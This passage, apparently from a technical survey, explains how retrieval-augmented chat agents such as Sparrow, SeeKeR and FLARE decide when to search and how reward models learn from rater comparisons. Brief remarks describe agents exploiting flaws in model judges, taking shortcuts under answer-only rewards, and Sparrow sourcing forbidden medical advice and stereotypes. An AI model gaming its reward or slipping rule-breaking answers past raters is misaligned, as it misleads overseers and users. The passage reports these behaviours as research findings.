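| | BlenderBot 1 | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 75.5 | 65.1 | 78.5 |
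| Knowledgeable | 36.2 | 27.9 | 46.5 |
| Engaging | 78.7 | 83.5 | 90.4 |
| Factually incorrect | 9.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

SeeKeR used its evidence much more than BlenderBot 2 but was hardly more accurate. BlenderBot 2 made few factual errors, perhaps partly because it showed so little knowledge. Some of SeeKeR's advantage came from its different initial training. When Shuster and colleagues gave BlenderBot 2 the same initial training, it used knowledge more often but became less engaging. SeeKeR still compared well with this version of BlenderBot 2.

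The middle step can also introduce errors, and the final step has no pages to check them against. Shuster and colleagues also tested a version of SeeKeR that continues a given text instead of chatting. Given a sentence about the writer Terry Teachout, it credited him with *The New Jim Crow*, a book by Michelle Alexander, after retrieving a page that mentioned both authors. In a chat, the ambiguous query "when was sorry created" led to the wrong knowledge and then to a wrong reply. In another chat, SeeKeR repeated a birth year for the film director Wong Kar-wai from the film database IMDb, which disagreed with Wikipedia. A person looking at both sources would have noticed the conflict, but it isn't visible in a single extracted sentence.

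### Reading more of the page

GopherCite instead takes a long excerpt and finds the relevant part itself. Menick and colleagues trained it with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. For each training example, they chose at random how many documents to include and how much of each, always keeping the passage that the target answer quoted, so GopherCite could work with either a few short excerpts or one long one. In use, it reads as much as possible of one document at a time and drafts answers from each. A reward model then picks the best answer.

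A long excerpt makes it less important for the search engine to find exactly the right sentence, but the model has to sort through more irrelevant text. GopherCite still draws each answer from a single document, so it is no better than Sparrow at comparing terns with puffins when the facts are on separate pages. Sparrow's developers considered GopherCite's approach but dropped it because the prompt and the whole conversation left too little room for long excerpts.

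Limiting evidence to 500 characters doesn't seem to have hurt Sparrow's answers much on single questions. Glaese and colleagues had Sparrow draft four answers from evidence for each of 121 questions from a Reddit forum, while GopherCite drafted sixteen. Raters judged 54% of Sparrow's answers supported and plausible, against 59% for GopherCite, with margins of error of more than seven points. They preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time. The systems also differ in their underlying models and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of evidence length, but it suggests that 500 well-chosen characters are often enough for one question.

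### A hundred searches in one context

Harder questions need facts from many pages, and current agents have room for them in their context windows. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,350 runs by five search agents. One of them, MiroThinker, has a context window of 256,000 tokens, about 125 times Sparrow's limit. MiroThinker typically made about 100 searches per question on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. An agent built on Qwen3-32B made at most about six. Two others that used the same software with different models made about 20 and 65, so the number of searches depends heavily on the model.

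Sang and colleagues used a language model to trace which earlier results each query and each part of the answer came from. Its links agreed well with those that people drew on 100 runs. On BrowseComp, 29% of MiroThinker's queries drew on more than one earlier result, as did 39% of the queries from each of two other agents. These agents can therefore combine sources in a way that Sparrow, with its single fragment, cannot. On WebWalker-Hard, a set of questions whose conditions an agent can mostly check separately, at most 11% of any agent's queries drew on more than one earlier result.

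But a long context also accumulates failed searches, repeated clues and irrelevant pages. An agent may check one of the question's conditions during a search it later abandons, then give an answer that doesn't meet that condition. It may also fill a gap from memory without looking the fact up. Sang and colleagues combined signs of such problems into a score for each run. Given one correct and one incorrect run by the same agent, the score ranked the correct one higher about 85% of the time. A language model that judged the runs from the full log did worse, which suggests that relevant evidence is hard to find in so much text.

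Messy searches tended to go with wrong answers, perhaps partly because harder questions lead to both. But some agents built a coherent chain of evidence for the wrong person or thing, and others reached the right answer after many unnecessary searches or from a remembered fact that they never checked.

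## Learning from human comparisons of replies with and without evidence

An agent that writes good queries and chooses excerpts well must also decide whether to search at all. Sparrow's developers based that decision on people's choices between replies that followed a search and replies that didn't.

### Four replies and a few questions

Glaese and colleagues showed each rater an unfinished conversation and four possible next replies. The agent wrote two of the replies from memory. For each of the other two, it wrote a search query, received a fragment of a web page and based its reply on that fragment. The rater saw the fragment next to the reply. The rater picked the best of the four replies, and the conversation continued from there.

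If raters prefer a reply with evidence, the agent probably made a worthwhile search with a good query and used the result well. If they prefer a direct reply, searching added nothing or made things worse. A rater who simply likes quoted sources still has to choose between two replies that have them. Glaese and colleagues compared three replies at a time when they tested finished agents because they worried that, with only two, raters might always favour the one with evidence, or always the one without, and not read carefully.

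Before choosing, raters also answered some questions:

| When | Question | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any reply | Should the AI search the internet? | Checking whether the agent searches when people think it should |
| For each reply with evidence | Is it plausible? Does the evidence support it? | Measuring how well the agent uses evidence, and training the reward model |
| For each reply without evidence | Is it plausible? Could facts from the internet support it? | Finding factual claims that the agent made without a source |

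Raters answered the question about searching before they saw the replies, so a persuasive reply couldn't influence their answers. Glaese and colleagues used these answers to check the agent's search decisions but not to train the agent.

An answer can be plausible or supported by its evidence without being both, as two of GopherCite's answers show. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it answered that they are the only fruit with seeds there, and quoted a page that made the same claim. Menick and colleagues list this answer as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain anything. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, it answered Castleford, which was plausible but not supported because the quotation mentioned only the rugby team.

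### From choices to scores

The preference reward model reads the conversation and one candidate reply, and gives the reply a score r. The softmax function then turns the scores of competing replies into probabilities:

P(rater picks reply i) = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j)

With two replies, this is the same as WebGPT's formula. Here is an example with four invented scores:

| Reply | Score | e^score | Predicted chance of winning |
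|---|---|---|---|
| A, from memory | 0.5 | 1.65 | 21% |
| B, from memory | −0.5 | 0.61 | 8% |
| C, with evidence | 1.5 | 4.48 | 58% |
| D, with evidence | 0.0 | 1.00 | 13% |

The model gives a 71% chance that the rater will prefer one of the replies with evidence. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.55 if the rater picks C and 1.55 if the rater picks A. If the rater picks A, training raises A's score in proportion to the gap between A's probability and 1 (0.79). It lowers each of the other scores in proportion to that reply's probability, so C's score falls the most.

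The full loss for one comparison, where b is the reply that the rater chose, is

L = α · L_label − (1 − α) · log[e^(r_b) / Σ_i e^(r_i)] + β · (Σ_i r_i)²

Glaese and colleagues print the middle term without its minus sign. This is presumably a mistake, because minimising that version would teach the model to make wrong predictions.

L_label measures how well the model predicts whether raters judged a reply with evidence to be supported and plausible. Raters can prefer a reply because it is friendlier or shorter, so their choice alone is a weak indication of whether the evidence was good. Adding this task also improved the model's predictions of preferences.

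The last term keeps the scores centred on zero. Adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the raters' choices can't determine the overall level. In the example, the scores add up to 1.5, and subtracting 0.375 from each would remove the penalty without changing any prediction.

Because the level is fixed, a score of zero can represent an average reply. If raters marked all the replies as bad, the loss treated the comparison as if an extra option with a score of zero had won. In the example, that option would have had an 11% chance of winning, so training would lower all four scores. In some rounds raters could also declare a tie, which trained the model to give the tied replies equal probabilities.

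Each comparison also includes a distractor, a reply taken at random from a different conversation. The real candidates are mostly on topic, so without distractors the model could learn to reward fluent, well-sourced text even when it doesn't answer the user. To build the training set, Glaese and colleagues split each choice into groups of three, each containing the winner, one of the losers and a distractor, so a four-way choice gives three groups.

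### Scoring a search before there is a reply

So far the model can score only finished replies, but an agent has to decide whether to search before it has one. Glaese and colleagues therefore created extra training examples by making two shortened copies of each reply with evidence, one ending after the query and the other after the search result. If people preferred the finished reply, its shortened copies also count as preferred.

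Suppose, in an invented case, that a user asks when the last known Tasmanian tiger died, and the rater prefers the reply with evidence. That choice becomes three comparisons:

| Cut off after | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| The query | Search query: last Tasmanian tiger death | "It died in 1956." |
| The search result | The same query, and a passage that gives the date as 7 September 1936 | "It died in 1956." |
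| The reply | The same query and passage, and "It died on 7 September 1936." | "It died in 1956." |

In the top row, the model compares a search query with a complete answer. It doesn't yet have the search results, so it has to learn which kinds of question and query tend to lead to replies that people prefer.

Suppose the reply with evidence wins 80% of the time in conversations like this one. Leaving the distractor aside, and writing d for the query's score minus the direct reply's score, the average loss is

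−0.8 · log[1 / (1 + e^(−d))] − 0.2 · log[1 / (1 + e^d)]

This is lowest when the predicted probability is also 80%, which happens when the gap d is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. If the reply with evidence won only 20% of the time, the best gap would be −1.39. The gap therefore estimates whether searching will improve the reply, much like Q_s − Q_d, but it leaves out the cost of the search. The second cut lets the model revise its estimate when a promising query returns a useless page.

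Sparrow's developers used the same scores both to pick the best of several finished replies and as a reward in reinforcement learning.

The reward model's input leaves out the search queries and results from earlier turns. If Sparrow answers a follow-up question using a passage it found two turns ago, the reward model scores the factual claim without its source.

The training set contained 73,273 comparisons. Evidence was optional in the largest group, 32,405 comparisons with four options each, and in another 11,362 with two, three or five options. GopherCite supplied 23,412 in which both replies had evidence, so the model could learn from them how to use a source well but not when to search. In the remaining 6,094, neither reply had evidence.

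### What the choices leave out

Raters often disagreed. When they picked the best of three replies in tests of the finished agents, they agreed 67% of the time, excluding ties. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44, so raters disagreed a little over half as often as they would have by chance. The raters were native English speakers with degrees who had completed a tutorial and passed comprehension checks, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

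Random disagreement does limited damage. If people really prefer one reply 90% of the time but three raters in ten choose by coin flip, that reply will win 78% of comparisons. The score gap that best fits the comparisons falls from 2.2 to 1.3, but the better reply still scores higher. But more data can't fix errors that raters share, such as trusting a quotation because it looks official.

For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues used only raters who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time on test comparisons. In the first round, 24 of 100 candidates qualified, and the final pool had 113 raters. This should make the data more consistent, but it also ties the reward more closely to the researchers' taste. For example, they suggested that raters break ties by preferring answers that take less reading.

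A single choice can also have several causes. A reply with evidence can lose because the question needed no search, the query was poor, Google returned a bad page, or the agent misread a good one. The shortened comparisons add to this problem because a good query counts as a loser whenever the reply after it was bad. With enough data, the model can learn that such queries usually win. But if the agent regularly misreads a certain kind of page, the model will learn to discourage searches that lead there. Discouraging those searches is right for the current agent but becomes a mistake once its reading improves, which is a good reason to keep collecting comparisons from newer versions, as Glaese and colleagues did.

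Finally, raters judged only the evidence in front of them. GopherCite's raters were told not to use outside tools such as Google, and they didn't see the source's web address. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study when several others had failed to replicate it. The rater and the reward model both see only the quotation, so neither can detect this. Glaese and colleagues report that Sparrow often found convincing search results to support medical or financial answers that its rules didn't allow, and even stereotypes. Many of the raters who compared replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have picked such answers without realising that the answers broke a rule.

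### Feedback on each step

Raters can instead report which step went wrong. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) tried this at Meta with BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. Crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with tasks such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. They marked each of its messages as good or said whether it needed a better query, better use of the search results or some other improvement. To correct a message, they wrote a better query, selected the relevant part of the results or wrote a better reply. The chatbot continued from the correction, so one bad search didn't ruin the rest of the conversation.

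The first training set had 38,523 chatbot messages. Workers marked 52% of them as good. They blamed the search query in 13%, the use of the search results in 18%, and something else in 17%. A system trained only on improved replies would have had no correction for the 31% of messages where the worker fixed an earlier step.

The table shows, for each kind of training, the percentage of messages that people judged good. The DIRECTOR method learns from good and bad ratings to steer the model away from unsuitable words while it writes.

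| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Better replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Corrections to each step | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Good or bad ratings, used to pick among several replies | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Good or bad ratings, with DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Corrections to each step and ratings, with DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Training on corrections to each step improved SeeKeR by 4.5 points more than training on better replies did, but the difference was only 1.7 points for BlenderBot 2. This is probably because SeeKeR has a separate step for extracting knowledge, which the corrections can train directly. In SeeKeR, query faults fell from 11.9% of messages to 8.6%, and faults in using the results fell from 12.5% to 10.5%. BlenderBot 2 also wrote better queries, but its faults in using the results rose from 18.6% to 20.8%. The advantage over better replies may be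 partly due to the larger number of corrections, since the experiment didn't hold the amount of feedback constant.

Xu and colleagues also used these corrections, along with other conversation data, to train BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion weights. People judged 64.8% of its messages good, against 43.0% for a language model of the same size that was given only a prompt. Feedback on small chatbots can therefore be useful for much larger ones.

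This kind of feedback takes more work than picking a favourite, and Xu and colleagues expect that ordinary users might not tolerate it. Their form also had no option for marking a search as unnecessary, so a worker could only mark it as some other issue and write a better reply. As a result, the feedback trained the search decision less directly than Sparrow's comparisons did.

### Model judges and rubrics

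By 2025 many developers had replaced human raters with programs. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that research a question and write up the answer, describes two common kinds of reward. In one, a fixed rule, such as an exact match, is used to compare the answer with a reference. In the other, a language model judges the answer against a rubric, or set of stated criteria.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent with 8 billion weights to write long, cited answers. Their judge checks a reply against each criterion k in a list written for that question and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1. The score is

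S = Σ_k (w_k · judgement_k) / (sum of the positive weights)

A negative weight marks something the reply should avoid. If a reply fully meets a criterion with weight 3, half meets one with weight 2, and commits a fault with weight −1, it scores (3 + 1 − 1) / 5 = 0.6.

A language model writes the criteria after reading search results for the question, so it can include facts missing from its memory. During training, the language model also compares the agent's latest answers and adds criteria that separate the good ones from the bad. For example, if the agent starts copying sources word for word to make its citations look accurate, the language model can add a criterion against copying. Sparrow also copied its sources this way, and Glaese and colleagues suggested further rules to prevent it.

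The average score on four tests was 54.7 before training. After 500 training steps, it was 54.8 with a single general rubric, 55.6 with criteria written for each question from the model's memory, and 56.7 with criteria based on search results. These differences are small, but the order makes sense because a judge can't catch a factual error if the relevant fact is in neither its memory nor its rubric. In a longer run, updating the criteria during training added as much as two points.

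In the main experiment, fine-tuning brought the agent's score to 53.9, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 59.6, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models writing the criteria and judging the answers. When the small model that the agent was built from did both instead, the score was 58.3. The judge therefore doesn't have to be much better than the agent. Checking an answer against specific criteria is easier than writing the answer, and the model that writes the criteria can compare several attempts.

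Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward during training didn't always mean better test results. Like human raters, a model judge can miss certain flaws, and an agent has many thousands of chances during training to hit on them.

Rubrics can also check evidence when the final answer is a single name. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) split each question into the facts that a full solution must establish. For a question about the birthplace of a museum's architect, for example, the agent must show who designed the museum and where that person was born. A fact counts only if the reply names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and a chain of supported facts connects it to the answer. Only 20 cited pages count, so the agent can't raise its score by citing everything it found.

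A wrong answer scores 0, whatever its citations. A correct answer scores 0.7, even if it was a lucky guess, plus up to 0.3 depending on how many facts it establishes compared with the best attempt at the same question.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter agent with a context limit of 64,000 tokens and tested it on BrowseComp. Within that limit, it scored 16.0% when rewarded only for correct answers and 17.9% with the citation reward. With twice the context, the version rewarded only for correct answers scored 18.9%, less than the 20.5% it scored before reinforcement learning, while the version with the citation reward scored 24.8%. Rewarding only the final answer seems to have taught the agent shortcuts that kept it from using the extra context.

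This work still uses human preferences, and reward models now also learn to recognise when a reply should decline to answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained a reward model on preferences between replies to retrieved text. On a test from the same collection as its training data, the model became better at recognising justified refusals, faithful answers and complete answers.

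A score for the whole answer still doesn't show how much each step contributed. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a judge that also scores each page the agent opens. The judge records the support found so far for each criterion and gives a page credit only for what it adds. If one page lists a drug's side effects and the next repeats the list, only the first gets credit. A search gets the credit of the pages it led to, plus a little for useful snippets from pages the agent never opened.

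A good search can therefore earn credit even if the agent later writes a bad report. The shortened comparisons in Sparrow's training couldn't ensure this for any single search. The agent averaged 61.7 on four tests, compared with 58.2 for an agent trained on the final report alone. The judge fills roughly the same role as Meta's crowdworkers did for SeeKeR, but no person has to read every page.

Rubric rewards have mostly been used to train agents that answer research questions, where a search is nearly always worthwhile. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which supplied the training questions for Dr.Credit, the rubric makes up 50% of the reward, format and citations 20% each, and the use of search tools 10%. Sparrow's raters could prefer a reply because the agent had not searched, but a reward like this gives no credit for not searching.

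## Choosing at each turn whether to search

At each turn, a dialogue agent must decide from the conversation whether to search or reply directly. Written instructions and penalties for unnecessary searches can influence this decision, but the agent still needs a rule for making it. The rules researchers have tried differ mainly in how much work the agent does before deciding.

### Always or never

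The simplest rules are to always search or to never search. Glaese and colleagues used agents that followed each rule as baselines for Sparrow. Neither rule suits a conversation that mixes factual questions with small talk, and even among factual questions, whether it is better to search varies.

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested both rules on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using 500 questions from each of six standard sets. Searching Wikipedia once per question raised the share of correct answers on HotpotQA from 28.6% to 41.0%, but lowered it on the quiz set TriviaQA from 63.6% to 61.0%. The drop on TriviaQA is small enough to be chance, but the 500 searches there brought no visible improvement.

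Averages like these hide the fact that searching helps on some questions and hurts on others. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. GPT-3 answered 34% correctly from memory and 41% when given a paragraph from Wikipedia. The paragraph corrected a wrong answer on 17% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 10%. The right answer appeared in 88% of the paragraphs that helped but in only 14% of those that hurt. Choosing correctly every time whether to search would have scored 51%, so with this model and search method, better decisions could add at most ten points to the score from always searching.

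### The likelier label

A language model assigns a probability to any text that might come next, including the labels in Sparrow's transcript. In some versions of Sparrow, the software computes the log-probabilities of "Search Query:" and "Sparrow:" as the next label and continues with the more likely one.

Each label is several tokens long, so its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a user asks how long Arctic terns live. In this invented example, the model gives the three tokens of "Search Query:" probabilities of 0.55, 0.98 and 0.99, whose logs sum to −0.63. It gives the two tokens of "Sparrow:", the label for a direct reply, probabilities of 0.35 and 0.99, whose logs sum to −1.06. The search label has the higher log-probability, so the model writes a query. If the user had just said thank you, "Sparrow:" would probably have had the higher log-probability.

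This takes little computation. In the prompted version, the probabilities depend on a prompt that the developers wrote for this decision. In the fine-tuned version, the model has learned to predict the next label from conversations that raters liked. Either way, the model estimates what usually comes next in similar conversations. This estimate is only indirectly related to whether the model's memory holds the answer, and it doesn't help predict what Google will return. If the results are useless, the agent can't go back and reply directly.

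The prompted version showed evidence on only 70% of the turns where raters thought it was needed. Fine-tuning raised this to 84%.

### Learning the decision from labelled examples

Google's LaMDA makes a similar choice, but only after drafting a reply. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe a model that answers from memory, then reads its draft and writes a line beginning with "TS", for toolset, or "User". The software sends a "TS" line to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and a "User" line to the user. After each result the model chooses again, so it can search several times. The developers set a maximum, four in their example, to prevent an endless loop.

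In that example, a user asks what LaMDA thinks of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft praises them and adds that Gascoigne inspired the artist Miró, which is very unlikely because Miró was already working in 1918, more than fifty years before Gascoigne's first solo exhibition. LaMDA searches for the two names twice, finds no connection, and replaces the claim with a sourced one about Gascoigne's practice of Japanese flower arrangement. A rule based on the user's message alone might well have skipped the search, because the user only asked for an opinion and the claim that needed checking first appeared in the draft.

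LaMDA learned when to search from crowdworkers, who worked through 40,000 turns of conversation. They looked for claims that needed checking, wrote the queries they would use, and corrected the replies. They did not check claims they considered common sense, a standard based on what people know rather than what the model knows. After this training, 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the world were attributable to known sources.

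Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, made the decision a separate step, in which the model outputs either "do search" or "do not search". They put together the training labels from existing data:

- Every question from three question-answering sets counted as a reason to search.
- In conversations where people could look things up, a turn counted if the person had used what they found.
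- In ordinary chat, a turn counted if the conversation contained an entity, such as a person or place.

The last of these is crude because it could trigger a search for "My sister just moved to Paris", which only needs a friendly reply. The search step also uses only the latest message, so it might classify "What do they do up there?" as a question but can't detect whether an earlier search has already answered it.

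Searching when it makes sense to also doesn't guarantee a good reply. On questions about recent news, people judged BlenderBot 3 more up to date than OpenAI's InstructGPT in 82% of comparisons, but more truthful in only 51%. BlenderBot 3 tended to copy its search results, including some that were wrong or out of date.

In *Self-RAG*, Asai and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to decide before every sentence whether to search, using labels derived from a stronger model. They asked GPT-4 whether web documents would help with a sample of tasks, and trained a smaller model to imitate its answers. The smaller model then labelled 150,000 training examples. The final agent learned from these to generate the labels itself, as special tokens meaning yes, no, or continue with the passages already retrieved.

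The agent doesn't have to follow the likeliest token. It can search whenever

P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no) + P(continue)] > δ

where δ is a threshold that developers can change without retraining. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.15, "no" 0.45 and "continue" 0. The ratio is 0.25. Asai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2 for most tasks, so the agent would search even though "no" is three times as likely. For a test that required citations, they set the threshold to 0.

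Raising the threshold made the agent search much less. Accuracy fell only a little on a set of health claims, but more on PopQA questions about rare subjects, which a model with 7 billion weights has learned little about.

GPT-4's labels reflect its own assessment of the task, so they can be wrong for a smaller model that knows less. *L-RAG* (2026) points out that this method requires fine-tuning on specially labelled data, so developers can't simply add it to an existing model.

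### Rare subjects and uncertain words

Other rules rely on an estimate of whether the model knows the answer. Mallen and colleagues found that GPT-3 was right more often about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get many views, so they searched only when a subject's monthly views fell below a threshold. They chose a separate threshold for each of 16 kinds of question, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, to maximize accuracy on a development set.

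The best version scored 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3 points higher than any version with a fixed rule. For popular subjects, it had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering, which also helps. Choosing when to search could halve the cost of running GPT-3. On a second set of questions, most of them about obscure subjects, it cut the cost by 15% with no loss of accuracy. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights gained little, because answering from memory was rarely better than searching.

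Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they generated their questions from templates, so each question has one clear subject. A follow-up such as "What do they do up there?" doesn't name its subject. Popularity is also a poor guide to whether to search when a question is about recent events. A famous football club's page gets plenty of views, but the model's memory can't contain last night's score.

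*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, a method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to its own words to decide when to search. The model first drafts the next sentence without searching. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, FLARE keeps the sentence. Otherwise, the software runs a search and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. Raising θ makes searches more frequent, from none at θ = 0 to one for every sentence at θ = 1.

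FLARE also builds the search query from the draft. In one example, the model drafts a sentence saying that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching for the whole sentence might return pages about the wrong university, so FLARE either removes the low-probability words from the query or replaces the sentence with a question such as "What university did Joe Biden attend?"

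On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, GPT-3.5 scored 72.9% without searching, 68.6% with one search at the start and 77.3% with FLARE. FLARE's accuracy fell when the model searched for more than half of its sentences. However, FLARE brought no significant gain on a set of conversations whose replies averaged about 20 tokens. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such short replies may not need several separate pieces of information.

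Later methods combine the probabilities differently. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) has the model draft a complete answer and calculates its average uncertainty:

u = −(1/T) · Σ log p_t

where p_t is the probability of token t and T is the number of tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, u is 0.34. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would keep this answer, while FLARE with θ = 0.6 would search because of the last token. An average can hide a single doubtful word that matters, such as a year. FLARE, on the other hand, can react to a doubtful word that doesn't matter. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) saves time by averaging over only the first few tokens of a draft, which could miss doubt about a date further on.

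Token probabilities have a more basic problem. As *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains, they mix missing knowledge with ordinary variation in wording. A model that is sure the last known Tasmanian tiger died in 1936 may still hesitate between "It died" and "The animal died". One solution is to sample several answers, group them by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups:

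H = −Σ p_g · log p_g

where p_g is the share of answers in group g. If five answers all say 1936, H is 0 however they phrase it. If two say 1936, two say 1930 and one says 1956, H is 1.05. This takes several complete answers for every decision, so researchers have also trained small classifiers to predict the result from the model's internal activations.

Models that reason at length can also report their own confidence. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) asks the model after each step to rate its conclusion from 0 to 100. It combines this rating with measures of how well the document collection covers the names involved and how consistent the reasoning is. On open-weight models, the ratings separated right from wrong conclusions with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

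Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 rules of these kinds. The table shows a few of them on two sets of questions, with the average numbers of model calls and searches per question.

| Rule | TriviaQA, correct (%) | Model calls | Searches | HotpotQA, correct (%) | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 63.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 28.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 61.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 41.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
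| Adaptive-RAG | 62.8 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 2.34 |
| FLARE | 64.8 | 2.1 | 1.39 | 37.2 | 5.1 | 4.07 |
| DRAGIN | 66.6 | 4.1 | 2.06 | 43.0 | 5.1 | 2.56 |
| Highest token entropy | 65.0 | 1.2 | 0.22 | 41.4 | 2.0 | 0.99 |

Adaptive-RAG uses a trained classifier to sort questions into those that need no search, one search or several. DRAGIN refines FLARE by ignoring common words such as "the" and writing better queries. The last rule finds the point in a draft answer where the model is least certain of the next token, and searches if the uncertainty there exceeds a threshold learned from training questions.

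On TriviaQA, the last rule triggered a search on only 22% of the questions and did about as well as methods that searched far more, though with 500 questions, differences of two or three points mean little. On HotpotQA the rule was barely selective, triggering a search on 99% of the questions.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that simple rules like this one match the complicated methods on questions that link several facts. But in their results on one set of such questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA, DRAGIN scored 45.6% and the entropy rule 37.6%. DRAGIN's advantage probably comes from searching several times, because they also found that it was poor at identifying what the model knew. More model calls don't always raise the score. On Natural Questions, one version of Rowen, a method that compares answers across languages and across models, called the model 55 times per question and scored 49.4%,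 while always searching scored 49.6% with one call.

All these rules estimate how good a direct reply would be, but a search is only worthwhile if it would lead to a better reply. Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that irrelevant or conflicting search results add uncertainty. On MuSiQue, another set in the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the model scored 10.6% from memory and 10.0% with a search. The entropy rule searched for practically every question and also scored 10.0%. A single search didn't help the model find the answers it didn't know.

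A model's uncertainty can still warn that its answer may be wrong. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model working on maths problems could choose to look up material. On one set of school problems, it did so for only 92 out of 1,319. It was most accurate when it looked nothing up, and the paper treats the choice not to look anything up as a sign of confidence. The higher accuracy is presumably partly because those problems were easier.

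### Writing both kinds of reply first

The best-performing version of Sparrow writes replies with and without search results before choosing between them. It writes four replies without search results. It also writes two search queries, takes two results for each, and writes one reply from each of the four results. The software then scores all eight replies and shows the highest-scoring one, a procedure called reranking. This version is called Sparrow@8 after the eight candidates.

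The score is

R = [e^r / (e^r + e^a)] · (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's score from the preference reward model, and a is the average score on held-out data. The first factor is therefore the predicted chance that a rater would prefer this reply to an average one. A second reward model estimates the probability p_i that the reply follows rule i, and the second factor is the geometric mean of these probabilities.

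Suppose the average preference score is 0. A reply with evidence has a preference score of 1.2, which gives a first factor of 0.77, and a rule mean of 0.80. A direct reply has a preference score of 0.3, which gives a first factor of 0.57, and a rule mean of 0.97. Their total scores are 0.61 and 0.56, so the agent chooses the reply with evidence. If that reply's rule mean were 0.60, its total would be 0.46 and the agent would choose the direct reply.

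One very low probability lowers the geometric mean more than it would lower an ordinary average, but the drop is still small when there are many rules. If a reply has a probability of 0.01 on one of Sparrow's 23 rules and 1 on all the others, the geometric mean is 0.82. In the example, the reply with evidence would then score 0.63 and win, even though the rule model gives it a 99% chance of breaking a rule. This may be one reason why well-sourced medical advice sometimes got through.

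Glaese and colleagues tested seven versions of the agent in conversation. The table covers turns where raters thought the reply needed outside evidence. The first column of figures covers only the replies that gave evidence, and shows the percentage that raters judged supported and plausible. The second shows how often the agent gave evidence, and the third is the product of the two.

| Version | Supported and plausible (%) | Showed evidence (%) | Product (%) |
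|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, likelier label | 57 | 84 | 48 |
| Prompted, always searches | 61 | 100 | 61 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68 | 87 | 59 |
| Prompted, likelier label | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| Prompted, best of 8 | 71 | 88 | 62 |
| Fine-tuned, best of 8 | 76 | 91 | 69 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 | 78 | 84 | 66 |

The first column ignores turns where the agent gave no evidence, so an agent can raise its score by being selective about when to give it. The prompted agent scored 61% when it always searched and 70% when it chose for itself. But when it chose, it left out evidence on 30% of the turns that needed it, so its well-supported replies fell from 61% to 49% of all those turns. By this measure, the fine-tuned agent with reranking did slightly better than the one with reinforcement learning. The measure is a little harsh, since leaving out evidence is sometimes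 right, for example when the agent declines to give medical advice.

Glaese and colleagues describe the margins of error in the first column as 90% intervals, but the numbers match a single standard error, so they are too narrow. Actual 90% intervals would be about five points either way for the last row and six for the prompted agent that chose by label. The two-point gap between the last two rows could easily be chance. The 19-point gap between the two fine-tuned versions is too large for that, but better search decisions can't explain all of it, because reranking also picks the best of several replies of each kind.

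To test this decision, Glaese and colleagues added 100 conversational questions to their mostly factual test set. Over 631 turns, Sparrow@8 agreed with raters about 90% of the time on whether to show evidence. Based on the table, raters seem to have wanted evidence on about 260 of these turns, so an agent that never showed any would have agreed with them about 58% of the time, and one that always did about 42%. Sparrow did much better than either, although its training data contained only preferences between replies, not direct labels for this decision.

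In 7% of cases, raters wanted evidence and Sparrow showed none. In 51% of these, the raters changed their minds after seeing the reply and agreed that evidence would not be useful. Sparrow may have been right, or the raters may have dropped a reasonable request because the reply was fluent. For the rest, Glaese and colleagues found three common explanations: Sparrow had correctly declined to answer a question, such as a medical one; all the search results were poor, so a direct reply scored higher; or the rater had made a mistake.

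### What each rule costs

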